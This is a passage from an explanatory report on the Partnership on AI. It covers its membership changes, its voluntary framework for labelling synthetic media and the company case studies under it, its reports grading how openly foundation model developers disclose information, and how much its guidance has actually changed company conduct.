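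Several organisations with reasons to object have stayed. The eight others that joined alongside Access Now were all still partners in March 2026. One of them, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, uses statistics to document abuses and has published critiques of machine learning in American criminal justice. The MIT Media Lab is also still a partner, though in 2018 Ochigame and colleagues urged its director to withdraw the lab from the partnership.

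The ACLU is the most important of the organizations that stayed, because it campaigned against facial recognition while remaining in the Partnership with companies that sold it. In 2024 one of its lawyers, Esha Bhandari, joined the board. The ACLU evidently thought it could fight Amazon over legislation and still work with it elsewhere. But its position was unusual, because its own Carol Rose had been on the first board, whereas Access Now was one of about a hundred partners and had no vote.

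Salesforce's status is unclear. It has been absent from the Partnership's lists since at least February 2021, and it does not appear in the Partnership's online directory of industry partners, though that directory is incomplete. Yet the March 2026 report quotes Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, on "our collaboration" within a steering committee on business uses of AI. Goldman was also an advertised speaker at the *2025 PAI Partner Forum*, which accepted applications from non-members. Salesforce is most likely a former partner that still takes part in some of the Partnership's work.

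### Baidu's two years as a partner

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the only company whose reason for leaving is on record. The Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu would be its first Chinese member. Lyons, quoted by CNN (2018), called this "an important step toward building a truly global partnership". The timing was awkward because the United States and China were in a trade war partly over technology, and some of the Partnership's American members were banned in China.

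Baidu's departure became public in June 2020. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume its membership in 2021. In a statement carried by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, Baidu said it was discussing renewal and still shared the Partnership's vision.

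Baidu left during the pandemic, and both it and the Partnership gave money as the reason. No evidence contradicts them, though headlines linked the exit to politics, and a company under political pressure might well prefer to blame its budget. If money was the reason, it may also help explain why the companies that joined in May 2017 left at a higher rate than the nonprofits.

Baidu has not been on any of the Partnership's lists since. The membership has otherwise become more global. It included no African or Latin American organisation in 2017, but Code for Africa and Data Privacy Brazil are now partners. In 2025 the Partnership also admitted Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that advises AI companies and governments on safety. The March 2026 list still includes none of the large Chinese companies that develop AI.

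## Voluntary guidance for AI companies since 2023, and whether companies followed it

Access Now left the Partnership partly because it had not seen companies change their attitude. The Partnership has since published much more advice for companies and asked some of them to report publicly on how they use it. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, released on 27 February 2023, has produced the most evidence of whether companies follow that advice. The document uses "synthetic media" for pictures, sound and video that someone has generated or altered, usually with AI. The results are often too realistic for an average person to recognise as artificial. The term covers both a forged video of a politician and a computer-generated face that a broadcaster uses to protect a source.

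### What the framework asks for

Three of the framework's twenty recommendations apply to everyone, and which of the others apply depends on an organisation's role. A social media platform may have more than one role.

| Role | Examples | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Toolmakers, open-source developers, app stores | Explain what a tool can do and its risks; embed signals that mark its output as synthetic; publish rules for its use and try to enforce them |
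| Creator | Large producers, influencers, activists, hobbyists | Explain how the people shown gave consent, except in reasonable art or satire; disclose synthetic elements, especially if they change how people perceive the content |
| Distributor | Broadcasters, social media platforms | Disclose synthetic content that they confidently detect; act promptly on harmful material |

Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as information in the file that software reads. The framework's suggestions for indirect disclosure include C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA attaches signed details of a file's origin and edits. An image generator can mark its output this way, and a social network can read the mark and show a label.

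Companies depend on one another to identify AI-generated content, which is a good argument for a body that brings them together. TikTok and the dating app Bumble both told the Partnership that they could identify this content more easily if toolmakers marked it, but neither company can make toolmakers do so.

The wording is gentle, however. Builders should make "best efforts" to embed signals, and platforms should use "reasonable" methods to find harmful material. It would be hard to prove that a company had ignored such advice, and the Partnership doesn't try, because it does not audit or certify anyone. The Partnership describes *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* on the framework's website as "like a constitution, not a set of laws", and said in an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that it "doesn't replace regulation".

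The ten organisations that backed the framework at its launch were Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the synthetic media start-ups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. None of the Partnership's founding companies was among them. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023 and Google later, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. Another five, mostly from civil society and academia, brought the total to 18. Amazon, Apple and IBM are not on the list.

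Supporters agreed to join a group that discusses the framework, attend one or two meetings in 2023, and contribute a case study each year. They did not promise to carry out any particular recommendation.

### The case studies

All 18 supporters submitted a case study: ten in March 2024, five that November and the last three in 2025. The Partnership lists only one from each, though supporters had originally committed to one a year. The Partnership had also planned to revise the framework annually, but the version online with the finished case studies still has the twenty recommendations from February 2023.

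The framework leaves so much room for judgement that it is compatible with both the BBC's decision to use AI and CBC's decision not to. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, with a spoken notice at the start and a caption whenever an altered face appeared. CBC considered using AI to hide a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because audiences were not yet familiar with the technology.

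*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), an analysis of the first round by two members of the Partnership's staff, covers a disagreement about labelling synthetic art. Respeecher, whose voice-cloning software film and game makers use, reported creators' concerns that obvious labels could spoil an audience's immersion. WITNESS, a rights group, warned that artistic projects could do unintended harm if they did not make clear that they were synthetic. Leibowicz and Cardona sided with WITNESS, though this was inconvenient for Respeecher, and concluded that even art should carry some disclosure by default, in a form that respects the work.

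It is harder to show that the framework changed a product. Adobe's case describes how it built C2PA signals into Firefly, its image generator, but Adobe had helped start the project that became C2PA, so it had little need for the Partnership's advice to use it. OpenAI is a more plausible example, because it added C2PA information to images from its DALL·E generator in 2024, a year after it backed the framework. But many of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, had also made commitments to the White House in July 2023 that centred on marking AI-generated images and sound, so either promise, or neither, may have influenced OpenAI's decision.

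### Meta's label and a burning flag in South Africa

Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains that Meta began marking posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. Meta relied partly on signals that other companies' tools embed in files. Some photo-retouching tools also embed these signals, so a photograph with a minor edit could get the same label as a wholly artificial picture. Many of the people who had made the pictures were surprised, and there was a backlash. Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for more context, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024).

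The difficulty was deciding how much editing should trigger a label, and the framework sets no threshold. The framework may have contributed to the original label, since it recommends labelling and Meta had supported it for almost a year. But Meta attributed the revision to user feedback, both in its public statement and in the title of its case study. It later moved the label on posts that AI had only edited into a menu, and Digital Watch pointed out that users could more easily miss it there. Wholly AI-generated posts kept a prominent label. That distinction may be sensible, but the label on edited pictures is now less visible than it was in May 2024.

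Meta's experience also influenced the Partnership on AI. In its case study, Meta predicted that AI would soon be part of most of what people see online. The Partnership quoted this prediction in its first policy recommendation from the November 2024 case studies, which was to define more clearly which uses of AI are "material". It suggested, as one option, reserving prominent labels for uses that change what the content means.

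Code for Africa, a nonprofit that works on digital democracy, went further and argued for disclosure of all content that AI had generated or edited, and for better training in newsrooms. It thought that the institutions that make and spread such content, rather than the audience, should have to explain it. Its case was about a video of the national flag burning that a South African political party distributed in May 2024, weeks before a general election. The party did not disclose that AI had generated the video. Voters were outraged, and the president called it treasonous.

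In *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, the Partnership on AI acknowledged that these recommendations could not have stopped the video, though a label might have reduced the anger. The party was not a supporter of the framework and had promised nothing. Code for Africa also had no product of its own to change, so its case is a useful account of a harm but not an example of a company following advice.

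The Partnership has blurred this difference. Its ten-year timeline lists 16 organisations that "reported on their adoption" of the framework in 2024. That count seems to include WITNESS's analysis of other people's art and the Partnership's own analysis of election risks.

### What participants said about the process

Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on the framework and on the earlier Deepfake Detection Challenge, later studied both as a doctoral student at Oxford. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) is based on interviews with 23 people. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part, seven in industry, three in media and three in civil society. The other ten were policymakers in Europe and North America. Leibowicz was still a full-time employee of the Partnership, knew several interviewees professionally and openly favoured multistakeholder work, but the Partnership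 had no editorial control over the study.

Given those ties, praise for the process is weak evidence. The criticism deserves more weight, because neither the author nor the participants had much reason to criticize a project they had worked on. One industry participant with experience of voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind, let alone collective action". The participant was speaking about such commitments in general, but came from one of the companies that the Partnership was trying to influence. A media participant said common labels are so hard to agree on partly because the companies that control screens guard every bit of space on them.

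One civil society participant who had stayed involved thought that the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was "just enough distance" between them. This is a more forgiving view of the Partnership's independence than Access Now's. Participants also valued the time to build trust, which let people from different organisations go beyond their employers' official positions.

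Many of Leibowicz's interviewees, including policymakers, saw voluntary guidance mainly as preparation for regulation, not a replacement for it. If they are right, the framework could be worthwhile as long as legislators used it, even if no company changed anything because of it. But the sample was small, and all three civil society participants came from groups that had chosen to work with the Partnership.

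### Tracking the companies that build foundation models

Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies adapt to many uses. In October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit in Britain, the Partnership published guidance on releasing them safely. The advice depends on how capable a model is and how the company releases it. For example, a company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own servers, but it has much less control once others can download the model. The committee that guided the work included people from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta, according to the Partnership's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*.

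The Partnership followed up on this guidance more than on its earlier advice. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for the Partnership, Pratt and Tanjaya chose four practices for documenting what happens after a model's release. They found that companies collected some of this information but generally did not share it. They returned to the subject in the Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (April 2026), reviewing more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 model providers.

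They divided the four practices into 19 smaller processes, as Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, explained. Sharing usage information, for instance, includes surveying users and publishing figures by country or industry. The Partnership then graded progress since 2025, separating the leading companies from the rest:

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Progress by the rest |
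|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and violations of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two grades for the rest because the Partnership's web page presents the results twice and the versions disagree. Overall, the results still show fairly clearly that the public knows more than before about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse is unknown.

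These grades measure disclosure, not safety. A company could publish detailed usage figures for a dangerous model, or handle incidents well but report them only to a regulator. The Partnership warned that disclosure was increasingly private.

The grades also can't show that the Partnership's guidance caused the progress. Six of the 13 providers (Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI) are not on the partner list in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025*. The early example of good practice on usage in the 2025 report came from Anthropic, one of the six. Its staff had helped guide the Partnership's work in 2023, so the Partnership may have had some influence, but companies evidently didn't need to be members to make progress.

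Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gave a gloomier outside assessment. It reported on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 15 areas, and described the whole industry as "systemically opaque" on subjects including how people use its models. Meta released no technical report for its main Llama 4 model, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 despite public commitments to publish them. Both are founding companies of the Partnership. Both assessments can be right, because the Partnership measured improvement, and a few leading companies can improve a great deal while the industry as a whole stays secretive.

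### Citations and changes in conduct

In its annual report for 2024, the Partnership on AI (2025) said it had "fostered changes in industry practice" and pointed to the synthetic media cases. Its timeline also lists three older claims, which vary considerably in strength.

The best example of a company following the guidance is Google DeepMind, which adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data enrichment in 2022. Data enrichment is the labelling and checking of data for AI systems, which companies often hand to poorly paid contractors. In November 2022 the Partnership announced that it was working with DeepMind on tools for doing this work responsibly. New procedures for hiring these workers would be a real change in conduct and would benefit people with little bargaining power. But the timeline doesn't show how many workers benefited or how their pay changed, and the claim that DeepMind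 adopted the recommendations comes from the Partnership itself.

Meta cited the Partnership's norms for publishing research when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation alone doesn't show that the norms changed how Meta handled the release.

The Partnership on AI says that its members "envisioned" the C2PA standard at a 2019 meeting and that their conversations inspired it. People closer to the work give the Partnership less credit. Leibowicz traced C2PA to a 2020 initiative by Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times and, despite working for the Partnership, did not mention the meeting. In its statement supporting the synthetic media framework, Adobe dated its Content Authenticity Initiative to 2019 and did not credit the Partnership either. The idea may well have come up at the meeting, since Microsoft was a founding company. That would make the Partnership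 a useful place to talk, but the companies designed and built the standard.

The Partnership lists several US agencies that have cited its work and says it helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Governments could eventually turn advice that companies can now ignore into legal requirements. To show that the Partnership influenced such rules, someone would have to identify provisions that came from it and would otherwise have been missing.

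### Company-run bodies

Anthropic's absence also limits the Partnership's reach, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and companies now have other places to cooperate. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safety of the most advanced models and admits only companies that develop them. The founders promised to consult civil society, but the Forum does not give nonprofits half of its board seats, as the Partnership does. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning a standards body.

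A small group of companies with similar technology can probably agree on technical safety measures faster than 142 partners can, and may share sensitive details they would not discuss in front of campaigners. But if the companies settle the important questions among themselves, a nonprofit gains less from belonging to the Partnership, however fair the Partnership's rules are.

### The planned report on results

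In 2026 the Partnership announced a more direct way to test whether work like its own has any effect. Organisations will list their actions and outcomes on a public site, the Global AI Progress Hub, and an annual *Measures of Progress* report will assess whether those actions produce real-world results. A working group that includes people from outside the Partnership will guide the report's methods.

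This would go well beyond the synthetic media cases, in which supporters described their own work and nobody checked it. The hub has a similar weakness because companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures, so the report will need evidence from other sources, such as workers, users or independent tests. The first edition had not appeared in Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* by 7 October 2026, the date of the newest publication listed there.
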